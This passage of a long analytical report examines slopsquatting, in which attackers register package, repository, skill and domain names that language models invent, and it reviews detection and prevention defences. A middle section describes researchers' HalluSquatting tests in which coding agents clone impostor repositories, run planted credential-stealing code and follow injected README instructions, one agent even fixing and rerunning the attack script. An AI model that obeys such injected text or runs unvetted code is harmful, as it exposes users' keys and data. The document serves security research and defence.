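The attacker controls only the first two steps. The rest depend on people and software the attacker never deals with, so the attack can fail in several places.

### What has to go right for the attacker

An attacker needs only the hallucinated package names that a model keeps repeating, since a name it invents once will catch nobody. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Lanyado took 20 questions that had produced a hallucinated name and asked each one 100 times on four models from early 2024. Lanyado reports repetition rates from 14% to 24% but doesn't explain the calculation. Spracklen and colleagues got a higher figure, 43%.

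The name must also be available for the attacker to register. On PyPI and npm it usually is, unless the registry blocks it. Lanyado found that attackers have fewer options in Go and .NET. Go has no central registry and its packages are hosted at web addresses, so many of the hallucinated names pointed to accounts or domains that somebody already owned. The .NET registry reserves prefixes such as "Microsoft" and "Google", so attackers can't register many of the invented .NET names.

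Then a developer has to ask something close enough to the attacker's question to get the same name. The attacker faces a trade-off, because models invent more names on unfamiliar subjects, but fewer people ask about them. Durnas, in *What is Slopsquatting?*, describes a colleague who asked a model how to connect a Node.js project to the OrientDB database. Connecting the two is possible but uncommon, and the model made up packages for it. An attacker who registered one of them might wait a long time before someone else asked about the same problem.

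Finally, the install has to go unchecked. A hallucinated name causes an install error, which can alert the developer to the problem, until somebody registers the name. Nesbitt observes in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) that package names rarely get any check beyond whether the install succeeded, and a slopsquatted package installs successfully.

### Estimating the number of installs

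For a single name, the expected number of installs is

$$\text{installs} = N \times p \times q$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions of a certain kind that people ask while the malicious package is online, $p$ is the chance that an answer contains the package's name, and $q$ is the chance that someone who gets that answer installs the package.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose developers ask models 20,000 questions a month about connecting a certain web framework to a certain database. One hallucinated name appears in 2% of the answers, and one in ten of the developers who see it run the install command. The attacker can then expect

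$$20{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.1 = 40$$

installs a month. Now suppose that coding agents handle half of the questions and install the package 60% of the time. Their 10,000 questions produce 120 installs, the other 10,000 produce 20, and the total rises to 140.

An attacker profits only from the invented names they have registered, so $p$ should cover only those names, not the model's overall hallucination rate, which covers every name it invents. The 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented account for 2,699 mentions in 199,840 responses, an average of 26 mentions per name, or one for every 7,700 responses. If one mention in ten led to an install (another made-up number), an attacker who had registered one name with the average number of mentions would need about 77,000 programming questions for each install. On the few questions that reliably trigger the name, $p$ could be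 close to one, but then $N$ counts only the people who ask those questions.

Researchers have measured $p$ quite well, but there appear to be no published figures for $q$ or $N$, so any estimate of how many developers will fall victim to slopsquatting relies on guesses for both. The companies that run the models are best placed to count $N$.

The formula also doesn't account for copied commands. If a developer pastes a hallucinated install command into a project's instructions, everyone who follows those instructions may install the package without asking a model. The two best-known harmless cases both involve copied commands.

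### huggingface-cli

Lanyado's empty `huggingface-cli` package had more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Security scanners download new packages automatically, so Lanyado also published a package with a meaningless name to estimate how many of the downloads came from scanners. Lanyado describes the 30,000 as authentic. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower count of more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024, or about 165 a day, which is still too many to dismiss as noise.

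Lanyado also found the install command in the repositories of several large companies. For example, the instructions for GraphTranslator, an Alibaba research project, included it. An article in the AI Incident Database lists Alibaba among the businesses fooled by AI.

This may be right, but nobody has shown it. The real command is also called `huggingface-cli`, so a person who knows it could easily type `pip install huggingface-cli` without a model's help, and so could whoever wrote Alibaba's instructions. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* says it is unclear whether the downloads came from generated code, bad advice on forums or users' own mistakes.

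Many people make this mistake. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido searched the documentation and scripts of npm packages for npx commands that used unregistered names. The npx tool runs an npm package and offers to download it if it isn't on the machine. In *npx Confusion*, he reports registering 128 of these names, 14 in July 2025 and the rest by January 2026. Together they were downloaded 121,539 times in seven months.

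The most popular was `openapi-generator-cli`, with 48,356 downloads. The real package is `@openapitools/openapi-generator-cli`, which includes the publisher's scope. Eriksen doesn't blame models for these names, although models may have written some of the documentation. The packages are a useful comparison for Lanyado's because a confusing name can explain tens of thousands of downloads without assuming that a model suggested it.

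Lanyado's test therefore proves that an attacker could have reached thousands of machines by registering a name that models suggest, but not that the package reached those machines because models suggested it.

### react-codeshift

The evidence that a model invented the name is much stronger for `react-codeshift`, which Eriksen registered on npm on January 14, 2026. The name merges those of two real tools for rewriting JavaScript code, jscodeshift and react-codemod. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced the invented name to a single change to a GitHub repository on October 17, 2025. The change added 47 model-written skills, with no sign that a person had reviewed them. At least two contained instructions for agents to run the nonexistent package.

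By the time Eriksen registered the name, it had spread to 237 repositories, all from the same source. About 100 are forks (copies of a whole repository) that keep the file in its original place, and one user had copied the file into more than 30 repositories. Eriksen found no major projects among the 237. Because the name spread through people copying skills, the count can't be used to estimate how often models invent it.

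The package had about 74 downloads on the first day. A new npm release normally gets 60 to 100 from scanners and registry mirrors. Over the next five days, the package had 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 downloads. Eriksen attributes these 12 downloads to agents following the skills, because downloads of unused packages normally drop to zero after the first day.

That is a reasonable guess, but a download count doesn't distinguish agents from people who ran the command by hand or researchers curious about the new package. If Eriksen is right, a package name invented by a model did lead to installs, though the name reached victims through a file rather than through a model's answer to each of them. The case is also very small, since an attacker would have reached perhaps two or three machines a day.

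### unused-imports

Unlike these two, `unused-imports` carried malicious code. Its name is a shortened form of `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`, a real add-on for the JavaScript code checker ESLint. OSV's *Malicious code in unused-imports (npm)* (2025), published on October 27, says the package fetched a program from an outside server during installation to steal access tokens. The report advises anyone who installed the package to treat the computer as fully compromised.

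The package belonged to a campaign called PhantomRaven. Koi Security's *PhantomRaven npm malware hidden in invisible dependencies* counts 126 packages with more than 86,000 downloads and presents the campaign as slopsquatting. It states that victims installed some of these packages because an AI recommended them, but it doesn't show a model recommending one or explain how Koi learned why the victims installed them. Its argument is based on the packages' names, which Koi considers close enough to real ones that a model could suggest them.

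Somebody might type this name for a simpler reason. ESLint lets developers drop the `eslint-plugin-` prefix in their settings, and a copy of the real add-on's instructions on Socket tells them to write just `unused-imports` there. Someone who sees that line in a project's settings and doesn't have the add-on could try to install it under the short name. A model trained on thousands of such settings files could make the same mistake, so the name alone isn't enough to tell whether a person or a model made it.

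Other researchers explain at least some of the names without AI hallucination. Sonatype's *PhantomRaven* (2025) reports 83 more packages and describes the campaign as impersonating brands such as Adobe and Airbnb. In *The Return of PhantomRaven*, Misal and Raj (2026) use the word "slopsquatting" for 88 later packages, but they describe one group of names as a bet on a human error, that developers would leave out a package's scope.

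OSV lists only version 9.9.0 of `unused-imports`. Such a high version number helps in dependency confusion but has no obvious use in slopsquatting. Together with the many company names on the list, it suggests that the campaign's author was mainly targeting companies' internal packages.

The packages' author later told Misal and Raj that the packages were meant to prove to companies that they were vulnerable, possibly in return for bug-bounty payments, and that there was no malicious intent. This explanation fits the evidence. Misal and Raj had compared the programs line by line and found that they collected email addresses, computer details and information about build systems, but apparently no passwords or keys. The two still objected to the amount of data collected and to the lack of any notice that the packages were research.

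In early February 2026, `unused-imports` was still getting 233 downloads a week, according to Durnas. npm has put the name under a security hold, which replaces the package with a placeholder. Durnas acknowledges that the downloads could come from models' advice, old documentation, or other packages that depend on it, and that Aikido can't prove what the attackers intended.

Nobody has shown that a model's suggestion caused any install of `unused-imports`. The case is good evidence that people will install a malicious package with a plausible short name, which typosquatters have known for years.

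### Packages labelled as slopsquatting

Security companies have since applied the label even more loosely. In August 2026, OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* described a campaign that published its packages within 48 hours. Despite its title, the report describes the names as either AI slopsquats or randomly generated, and it includes no test of whether any model suggests them. Publishing hundreds of names in two days looks more like automatic generation than a search for names that models repeat.

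OpenSourceMalware has labelled the package `events-channel` in two ways. On its podcast, the organisation used the package as an example of an attacker exploiting a hallucinated name, and reported 168,000 downloads. But Paul McCarty, a researcher there, told The Hacker News (2026) that it was a typosquat boosted by search-engine optimisation. Both labels could be accurate. Still, a count of slopsquatting attacks that relied on such labels would mostly reflect how whoever assigned them prefers to classify packages.

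### What happened to 2,282 invented names

Churilov instead started with names that models were known to have invented and checked who registered them. On April 29, 2026, Churilov privately sent PyPI's security team and Socket the list of names that all five models had invented. The next day, Churilov turned the study into an experiment by accidentally uploading the list to a public repository, where it stayed until November 7.

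Nesbitt had argued that attackers don't need a model, because they can take hallucinated names from published research. If so, people should have registered the published names more often than the unpublished ones. Churilov wrote down the rules for the comparison before looking up any name. The main test compared the published names with names that exactly four of the five models had invented, matched by length and by how often the models produced them.

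| Names | Registered by November 7, 2026 |
|---|---|
| All published names | 1 of 104 (1.0%) |
| All unpublished names | 24 of 2,178 (1.1%) |
| Main test, published | 0 of 87 (0%) |
| Main test, unpublished | 2 of 101 (2.0%) |

Publication had no detectable effect. In the main test, the published names did 2.0 percentage points worse, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.9 points worse to 2.5 points better.

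The test was too small to find anything but a large effect. If 1% of unpublished names get registered, publication would have had to raise the rate to about 10.5% for the test to have an 80% chance of noticing. A smaller effect could easily have escaped it. Suppose publication tripled the rate to 3%. The chance of seeing no registrations at all among 87 names would still be

$$0.97^{87} \approx 7\%$$

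The list also got little exposure. Churilov knows of only 20 downloads of the archived list and one public copy of the repository, so attackers may never have seen it. PyPI's rules left only 41 of the Python names on the original list open to registration, so many of the 87 were never available to register. The result offers some reassurance to researchers who worry about having leaked a list, but it is weak evidence that publishing one is safe.

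Of 2,282 invented names, somebody registered 25, or about 1.1%, in roughly six months. One of these packages carried malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty. The other 22 contained files that Churilov didn't inspect, so more than one of the 25 may have been malicious.

The 25 registrations do not show that anybody was slopsquatting, because models invent sensible-sounding names and honest developers also choose sensible names. To distinguish slopsquatting from coincidence, a researcher would need a list of equally plausible names that no model invents, and would have to check whether people register those at a lower rate. Churilov has no such list and draws no conclusions about intent.

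### Suggested names that once carried malware

Churilov also found that the models suggested at least 23 package names that had been used for malware before the experiment. Thirteen were on npm, which had replaced the packages with placeholders. The other ten were on PyPI, where the packages no longer exist.

Churilov calls such names natural targets because models keep suggesting them after the malware is gone. This is less worrying for the 13 names on npm. When Socket reviewed the original list, it classed names with placeholders as unexploitable.

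It is unclear whether the 23 were earlier slopsquatting attacks, because the order of events is unknown. The attackers may have chosen names that models were already inventing. They may equally have chosen names that people often get wrong, which models then learned from the same people. "Malware" is also a broad term in these records. According to OpenSourceMalware, bug-bounty researchers accounted for between 25% and 41% of the malicious packages added to OSV between October 2024 and January 2025.

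### A potential threat or a hidden one

As of early December 2026, investigators do not appear to have publicly traced any malicious install to a model's suggestion. Slopsquatting may still be mostly a potential threat. Few people register the invented names, the one clear case of a name spreading from a model led to about a dozen downloads, and attackers have better options. For example, the three most popular names in Eriksen's collection drew 96,103 downloads, and anyone could have found them by searching public documentation.

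The other reading is that the attacks happen and the usual records can't reveal them. A registry can count requests for a package, but a request doesn't record whether the name came from a model, a forum or the user's memory. Conffab's *LLMs can’t stop making up software dependencies and sabotaging everything* quotes Seth Larson telling The Register that it is "difficult, and likely impossible" to count installs caused by hallucinations without more openness from the companies that provide the models. Feross Aboukhadijeh, chief executive of Socket, which sells protection against such attacks, said in an article in the AI Incident Database that he had seen hallucinated names in generated code "firsthand", and that sometimes the install succeeds because an attacker has taken the name. He didn't identify a package in the quoted remarks.

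The missing records are a better reason to avoid estimating the number of attacks than to think there are many. Investigators can't see why a victim typed a name, but they can see the malicious packages and check their names against those that models produce. Churilov did this and found a few dozen matches at most, nearly all older than the experiment. Widespread slopsquatting on the names these five models produce most often would probably have left more matches.

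A coding agent's log is a better record because it can contain both the model's suggestion and the install command that followed. A company that found a malicious package on a developer's machine could use it to check where the name came from. The registries' logs of failed requests (404 errors) could also help. If requests for a name began just after a new model came out, that would suggest the model was the source. But Nesbitt has heard people call these logs "toxic waste" because they would be so useful to attackers.

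## AI agents that fetch invented repositories, skills and web addresses

A coding agent can write an install command and run it before anyone has read the name in it. The agent also reads what it downloads, and that text can change what it does next. An attacker who registers a name that a model invented can therefore do harm with written instructions as well as with malicious code.

### Prompt injection

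An agent works in a loop. The model reads the conversation so far and writes a command, then the software around the model runs the command and adds the result to the conversation. If the command downloads a project and opens its README, the introductory file that most projects have, the README's text joins the user's request in the model's input. The model has no reliable way to tell which sentences to obey and which to treat only as information.

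In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by writing text that gets a language model to follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text in. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text in something the model will read while working for someone else, such as an email, a calendar invitation or a web page.

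The attacker still has to get the instructions in front of the model. Email can reach a chosen victim, but many coding agents don't read it. Attackers can also use web pages, but they can rarely alter a popular page, and few agents open an obscure one. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows a way to avoid these limits. The attacker works out which wrong addresses agents tend to invent for popular projects, registers one, and puts the instructions there. The researchers call this adversarial HalluSquatting.

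### Guessing who owns a repository

A GitHub repository's address consists of the owner's name and the repository's name, as in `vinta/awesome-python`, a well-known list of Python resources. People remember a project's name but rarely its owner, so they tell an agent to clone the project (download a copy) by name, and the agent has to fill in the owner.

Spira and colleagues asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for the command to clone each of 15 repositories, 100 times per model. Five dated from 2013 to 2018, and the other ten dated from 2025 and had appeared on GitHub's trending list. The models named the wrong owner in 0.9% of answers about the old repositories and 92.4% of answers about the recent ones. In 53 of the 60 pairings of a model with a recent repository, the model never named the right owner.

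The researchers attribute the gap to training data, which can't include the owner of a repository created after developers collected the data. Fame probably matters too. Each of the old repositories had more than 180,000 stars, GitHub's version of likes, while most of the recent ones had fewer than 30,000, so the web contains much more text about the old ones. The study doesn't show how models perform on old but obscure repositories. Newer models will name the owners of the 2025 projects correctly, but their training data will lack next year's trending projects.

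When the models named the wrong owner, it was often an existing GitHub account, which only its holder could exploit. Only 27% of the answers about recent repositories gave an owner's name that was free to register. That figure is still high, but it measures the danger better than 92% does. Many of these names were also easy to predict because the models tended to reuse the project's name as the owner's, so an attacker could guess them without querying a model.

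Slopsquatters face a trade-off between subjects that models don't know well and subjects that are popular with users. Targeting trending repositories also lets an attacker avoid this trade-off, because these repositories are new to the models and many people want them.

### Searching before fetching

An agent can look a repository up instead of guessing its owner. Spira and colleagues tested this with Cursor CLI, the command-line version of a popular coding assistant, on five recent repositories. The agent found the right owner in 877 of 939 runs (93.4%) when it searched the web first, and in 4 of 442 (0.9%) when it didn't. The agent chose when to search, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. But without a search it did about as badly as the models did from memory, so the search probably accounts for most of the difference.

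Searching doesn't help much when several projects share a name. When told to clone one such repository, Gemini 3 Flash searched in every run but chose the wrong owner in 55% of them.

Whether an agent searched at all depended on the model and on how the user phrased the request:

| Model in Cursor CLI | Request | Searched first | Wrong owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Clone the project | 99% | 12% |
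| Gemini 3 Flash | Write the command that would clone it | 2% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Clone the project | 21% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Write the command that would clone it | 49% | 50% |

Few users would guess that such a small change in wording could decide whether the agent checks the address.

The software around the model also matters. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, searched in only about 15% of runs on the ten recent repositories. When it produced an address, it named the wrong owner 82% of the time. On the same repositories, four of the six models in Cursor CLI were wrong 1.5% to 8% of the time.

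An update can change these rates quickly. In tests with the same model and one repository, the January 2026 version of Cursor CLI gave the wrong owner in at least 65% of runs. The April version gave the wrong owner in under 6% of runs when told to clone the project, but in 90% when asked to print the command. Spira and colleagues recommend that developers build the search into the tool that fetches repositories, so that it no longer depends on the model choosing to search.

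### From the wrong repository to a running program

To test the whole attack, the researchers used a popular project that makes Apple's AirPods work with other companies' devices. They registered the name that models most often invented for the project's owner and uploaded a harmless copy of the project under that name. They added the malicious files only on their own test machine, so no outsider could download them.

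They then gave six coding assistants 20 trials each and recorded whether the assistant fetched the impostor and whether it went on to run the researchers' code.

| Assistant | Model | Fetched the impostor | Ran the code | Share of all trials | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf | SWE-1.5 | 20 of 20 | 13 | 65% | 43% to 82% |
| Cline | KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | 11 of 20 | 9 | 45% | 26% to 66% |
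| Copilot Chat | GPT-4.1 | 7 of 20 | 7 | 35% | 18% to 57% |
| Cursor CLI | Grok Code | 17 of 20 | 6 | 30% | 15% to 52% |
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 of 20 | 5 | 25% | 11% to 47% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 | 10 of 20 | 4 | 20% | 8% to 42% |

Twenty trials are too few to rank most of these assistants. Cursor's five successes, for example, are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 47%. Each assistant also used a different model, and newer models have since replaced most of them.

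Cursor CLI fetched the impostor in 17 trials but ran the code in only six. Copilot Chat fetched it in seven and ran the code every time. A check on the address would have stopped all seven attacks on Copilot Chat, and nothing stopped them after the fetch.

The researchers tested all six assistants on a single repository, which was an unusually good target. When they queried the six models directly, about 57% of the answers contained the invented owner's name. For the ten other recent repositories, no single address made up more than about 35% of the answers. The rates in the table are therefore probably higher than an attacker could expect from a typical trending project.

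After cloning the project, Gemini CLI and Cline sometimes opened the README without being asked and followed its instructions. Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot Chat generally waited for an ordinary follow-up from the user, such as a question about how to run the project. The code was disguised as an installation check. It searched the machine for files of passwords and access keys, which the researchers had filled with fakes, and sent them to the researchers' server.

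The README in these trials listed running the program as a step for the user and contained nothing aimed at AI, so a trusting person could have fallen for it too. In other trials, the researchers used cruder text that addressed AI agents and told them to misuse their tools, for example by sending out a summary of the conversation. This worked in 4 of 20 trials on Cursor with GPT-5.2 Codex and 7 of 20 on Gemini CLI. Spira and colleagues report that no coding assistant refused because of what the instructions contained. In one run, an agent fixed a mistake in the researchers' script and reran it until it worked.

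### Skills with invented names

Personal assistants make similar mistakes when they install skills. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on the user's machine, takes requests through messaging apps and can run commands. Its users get skills from a marketplace called ClawHub, which had more than 56,000 in spring 2026. Each skill has a title for people and a separate install name for the software. Spira and colleagues found two ways assistants get the install name wrong.

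In one type of error, the assistant drops a word from the name, most often "skill". The researchers blame ClawHub's own installation guide, which the assistant reads before each install. The guide repeats "skill" so often that the model seems to treat it as filler. When the researchers queried six models directly without the guide, none made this mistake, although some invented other install commands. In the other type, a skill's title differs so much from its install name that the assistant makes up an install name based on the title. Even a user who copies the title from ClawHub can trigger this error.

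The researchers asked OpenClaw to install ClawHub's second most downloaded skill 40 times, using four different models. It never installed the right one, and in 38 attempts it used the same unregistered name. Across 14 skills with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 127 of 140 attempts (91%) led to an unregistered name. The researchers had picked those skills because their names made one of the two errors likely, so 91% isn't the rate for skills in general.

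Searching the marketplace didn't always lead the assistant to the right skill. Three of the skills had Chinese documentation, and none of them appeared in ClawHub's top ten results for a request in English. The researchers' own entries, which had English names, ranked first in each case.

For skills, the researchers ran ten installation trials and ten execution trials, then multiplied the two success rates to get an overall rate. With a skill that opened a reverse shell, the overall rate on OpenClaw was 100% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 80% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 40% with GPT-5.4. It was also 100% on ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, two smaller assistants that can use the same marketplace. With only ten trials, a perfect score is compatible with a true rate of about 70%.

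GPT-5.4 did better because it was the only model that read all of the skill's scripts before running them, and it sometimes refused to run them. Blocking only one way of sending data was less effective. ZeroClaw blocked the usual command, but the attack sent the user's conversation through the web browser instead.

The researchers never uploaded a malicious skill, so they didn't test ClawHub's scanners. Spira and colleagues cite a count of 824 malicious skills that others had found on the marketplace, so attackers have got past those scanners without needing invented names.

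### The vendors' replies

The researchers reported the problem to the companies and projects involved, and most replied that it was outside the scope of their security programmes:

- GitHub said that creating a repository under an available name is expected behaviour, and that the risk comes from models and agents.
- Anthropic and OpenAI said their programmes exclude problems with what a model writes. Anthropic added that the assistants tested were other companies' products.
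- Cursor said its programme excludes prompt injection, including requests to clone an untrusted repository.
- OpenClaw said that its security policy treats any skill the user installs as trusted.
- NanoClaw said the attack stayed inside the container in which it runs each agent.

Each of these answers is defensible, but together they leave nobody responsible for the wrong name. GitHub doesn't control what the models write, and the model companies don't control the assistants or the names that strangers register. OpenClaw's answer assumes that the user chose the skill, but the user had asked for a different one. A container like NanoClaw's protects the rest of the computer, but an attacker can still take any data the agent can access.

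Three replies were more promising. Google filed a bug for its product team to evaluate, and Cline said it would consider warnings or other guardrails. ClawHub agreed that invented names are a supply-chain risk, and was considering reserving the most dangerous names and making assistants confirm a skill's identity before installing it. It also pointed out that an attacker would have to get a malicious skill past its scanners.

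Spira and colleagues also suggest that platforms could forbid two owners from using the same repository name. That would be hard to introduce on GitHub, where people routinely copy a project to their own account and keep its name. Reserving the names that AI agents are most likely to invent would be much less disruptive.

### Invented web domains

Language models also invent web addresses. Unit 42 at Palo Alto Networks measured this for 913 well-known brands. It wrote 685,339 questions about the brands' services, such as where to find a billing page or a test server, and put them to two small, inexpensive models released in 2025. The models gave about 2.1 million different addresses, about 37% of which led nowhere.

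Unit 42 used these dead addresses to compile a list of about 250,000 domains that anyone could register. That figure conflicts with its other results, because Unit 42 classifies only about 87,600 of the dead addresses as having an unregistered domain and the rest as invented pages or subdomains of existing domains. If that classification were accurate, at most 87,600 domains could be available. Some of the invented subdomains evidently belonged to unregistered domains, so the categories are probably less strict than their descriptions suggest.

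The questions were also designed to draw out invented addresses, for example by assuming that a service existed. The results show how many names an attacker could collect, but they don't measure how often an ordinary user would get a false address.

Unit 42 then watched for new registrations of the domains on its list and says it had 18 to 51 days' warning before attackers registered one. On March 8, 2026, the models produced a domain resembling that of a postal service's online marketplace. Someone registered it 23 days later and used it for a fake shop that stole payment details. Unit 42 had 51 days' warning of another domain, which offered a malicious Android app in the name of a different postal service.

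The cases the company presents as proof don't show that attackers are exploiting invented domains, a practice it calls phantom squatting. People who build fake websites have always combined a brand's name with words like "login" or "business", and language models do the same. The list holds an average of about 270 domains per brand, so some matches would be likely even if no attacker had ever consulted a model. In one of Unit 42's own examples, a fake site for a bank in the United Arab Emirates, the attacker registered the domain 11 months before the models produced it.

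The evidence shows that the person behind the fake shop used an AI coding assistant to help build the site, but not that the assistant suggested the domain. Unit 42 also does not describe any victim who reached one of these sites because a model recommended it.

The list could be useful regardless of the attackers' intent. Filters that block dangerous websites rely largely on past reports, so they tend to miss a domain on its first day. A company that knows which domains to watch can respond within hours of a registration. But Unit 42 doesn't report how many domains on its list were registered, or how many of those registrations were harmless, so it is hard to estimate how much work monitoring them would take.

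Agents may be at greater risk from such domains than people are. A person who lands on a fake login page still has to type in a password, but an agent that fetches a false address may already have sent an access key with its request. The agent also reads whatever comes back, which could include a prompt injection.

### Unclaimed names in llms.txt files

An agent can also fetch the wrong thing by following a company's own documentation. Many websites now have a file called `llms.txt`, which gives language models a short summary of the site and a list of its most important pages. Jeremy Howard proposed the format in September 2024, according to Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026), which examined 584,107 such files. On software companies' sites, the file often includes installation instructions.

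In August 2026, researchers reported checking these files on 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology companies. On 120 of them, about 2%, a file pointed to an unregistered package or domain. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* identifies the researchers' company as Pandex and reports 237 such references.

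Most of these names appear to be ordinary mistakes, not inventions by a model. A company may mistype a name, or the file may go out of date when the company renames a package or lets a domain expire. Eriksen had found the same kind of error in July 2025, when a database tool's documentation included an instruction to run a package that didn't exist. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists hallucinated documentation as another possible cause, so models may have invented some of the names. Either way, one written mistake can mislead many agents, as happened with `react-codeshift`.

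The researchers registered a handful of the unclaimed names and uploaded harmless packages that contacted their server when run. According to *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026), a machine at a Fortune 500 company contacted the server within an hour, and a few dozen more machines followed, some at other Fortune 500 companies and some at startups.

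Security scanners alone could account for a few dozen installs. But these packages also recorded which programs had started the installation, and those records showed that coding agents were involved, including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. The records are better evidence than a download count, and they come from real companies' machines, whereas the HalluSquatting tests took place on the researchers' own. The published accounts don't give the number of installs that came from agents.

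Searching first worked well for repositories, but it offers little protection when the wrong name appears in an official file on the company's own website. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, told an interviewer that agents "treat vendor docs as ground truth" and that the people supervising them don't question the documentation either. The file's author wrote it in good faith, so it isn't a prompt injection, and it becomes dangerous only when somebody else claims the name.

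An attacker may already have used the method to deliver real malware. Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers found one such case.

An attacker who gained access to a company's website could also edit its `llms.txt` file directly. webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) examined the sites of 110 hosting companies that publish this file and concluded that none had a control that would detect a change. An outside audit can show whether a file is signed, but it can't rule out internal monitoring.

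Companies can find unclaimed names more easily than they can detect a malicious edit. A short script can look up every package and domain the documentation mentions and report any that don't exist. It would miss a name an attacker had already registered, so somebody would also have to check who owns the names that do exist.

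## Defences against invented package names

People who write code with language models are usually advised to check that a package exists before installing it. This check gives a warning only while nobody has registered the name, when the installation would fail anyway.

Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, gives the example of a developer who asks for a Python tool that extracts tables from PDF files. The model may suggest `pip install tabula`, when the developer needs `tabula-py`. PyPI has a package called `tabula`, so the name passes an existence check, but that package formats text tables and has nothing to do with PDFs. Its last release was in November 2012.

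In this case the developer is left with a broken program. If an attacker had owned the name, the check would have had the same result. Inspecting the package more closely may not help either, because an attacker can write a convincing README, documentation and GitHub repository, as Spracklen and colleagues point out. An attacker can also sign the package, because they own the name.

The check can also flag legitimate names. Schipper looked up the 34 packages that a set of coding agents had proposed installing in August 2026. The only one missing was Schipper's own unpublished package. An early version of the script had also mistaken three ordinary words for package names, including "both" and "installation", and the registries had packages under all three. Because millions of names are taken, a package's existence is weak evidence that it is the right one.

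Checking a name when the model first writes it is still worthwhile, because an invented name can spread through instructions and skills before anyone registers it, as `react-codeshift` did. A lookup takes one web request and could stop the spread early.

### A two-layer detector for local models

A better detector has to judge packages that do exist. In August 2026, Akash Raj and Sargam Sahu described one in *Names Can Hurt*, designed for the smaller open models that people can run themselves. It works as follows:

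1. It collects package names from the import lines and install commands in the model's code.
2. It looks up each name on PyPI. If the name is missing, it consults a table of 24 import names that differ from their package names, such as `cv2` for `opencv-python`, and flags any name it can't match.
3. If the package exists, a classifier decides whether it looks suspicious.
4. If the detector flags anything, the model tries again. After a second failure, a larger model takes over.

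The classifier uses ten features. Eight describe the package's name, including its length, whether it contains words like "super" or "ai", and how closely it resembles the name of one of 15,000 popular packages. The other two are the number of listed maintainers and whether the package links to GitHub. The classifier does not use the package's age or download count.

Raj and Sahu tested the system on 300 programming requests, 105 of which they had written to provoke invented names. Llama 3.1 8B produced code with no flagged packages on the first try in 186 cases, and a second try fixed 28 more. The larger Llama 3.3 70B fixed only 14 of the 85 requests it received, perhaps because the two models often invented the same names. In total, 228 requests (76%) ended with no flagged packages. For the other 72, the developer would get a warning instead of a clean answer.

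The detector raised 179 flags, 90 of them for packages that were already on PyPI. Raj and Sahu conclude that about half of the hallucinated names belong to squatters or low-quality lookalikes, but their evidence is weaker than it seems because the detector may have flagged correct code in many of these cases. Six names, including `pil`, `faiss` and `tabula`, account for 54 of the 90 flags, and all six are the correct import names of well-known projects. The detector also reads import lines, and a program that uses `tabula-py`, for example, should contain the line `import tabula`. Raj and Sahu also hadn't checked every flagged package to see whether it was an honest project.

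The classifier scored between 0.83 and 1 on F1, which penalises both missed names and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. But each test set contained only 2 to 12 hallucinated names. A much simpler rule, which flags any package with neither a listed maintainer nor a GitHub link, did just as well. An attacker could probably get past that rule by adding a link, which Raj and Sahu didn't test. The classifier would burden honest developers more than attackers, because it tends to flag new packages for months after their release.

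### A detector that estimates probabilities

A detector that only answers yes or no has to treat a missing package and a merely unfamiliar one alike. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, instead estimate the probability that a name is hallucinated or that an attacker has registered it. A name missing from PyPI starts at 98%. A package first published in the past 180 days starts at:

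- 40% if it has had only one release
- 30% if its author field is empty
- 25% if its description is empty or a single word

If several of these apply, the detector uses the highest. It doesn't consider download counts, which would be an unreliable guide, since Lanyado's empty package was downloaded tens of thousands of times.

The probabilities change as people investigate the flags. Each rule starts with two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which act like earlier counts of correct flags and false alarms. After $s$ more correct flags and $f$ more false alarms, the probability is

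$$p = \frac{\alpha + s}{\alpha + \beta + s + f}$$

The rule about empty author fields starts with $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 7$, which gives a 30% probability that a flag is correct. If the next 20 flags are all false alarms, the probability falls to 3/30, or 10%. A company could block everything above 50% and have a person review the rest. The researchers estimated the starting values for new packages rather than measuring them.

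Hillah and colleagues tested the detector on 1,734 programs written by six models. Using registry lookups alone, it caught 88.1% of the programs that named a missing package, and 95.6% of its flags were correct. Adding the rules about new packages lowered the share of correct flags to 91.5% without catching any more of these programs.

That looks like a poor tradeoff, but the test could not have shown a benefit. Hillah and colleagues counted a name as hallucinated only if it was missing from PyPI, so any flag on an existing package counted as a false alarm. The new rules added ten flags, six for `pyzenith` and four for `chartcraft`, two recent packages with no author listed. They don't accuse either package of being malicious. The test therefore shows that the rules flag unusual packages, but not that they catch attacks.

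All 244 programs with hallucinated names came from prompts about obscure or invented libraries, and the 1,134 programs written for more ordinary tasks had none. In everyday work, most flags on new packages would therefore probably be false alarms that somebody has to review. An attacker could avoid being flagged by filling in the package's author and description and waiting six months.

### Retrieval, self-checking and fine-tuning

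Detectors look for bad names after the model has written them. Other defences try to keep the names out of the answer. Spracklen and colleagues tested three on two small models:

- **Retrieval:** They had Llama 2 write short notes on what 20,000 popular PyPI packages are useful for. A search then added the five most relevant notes to each question.
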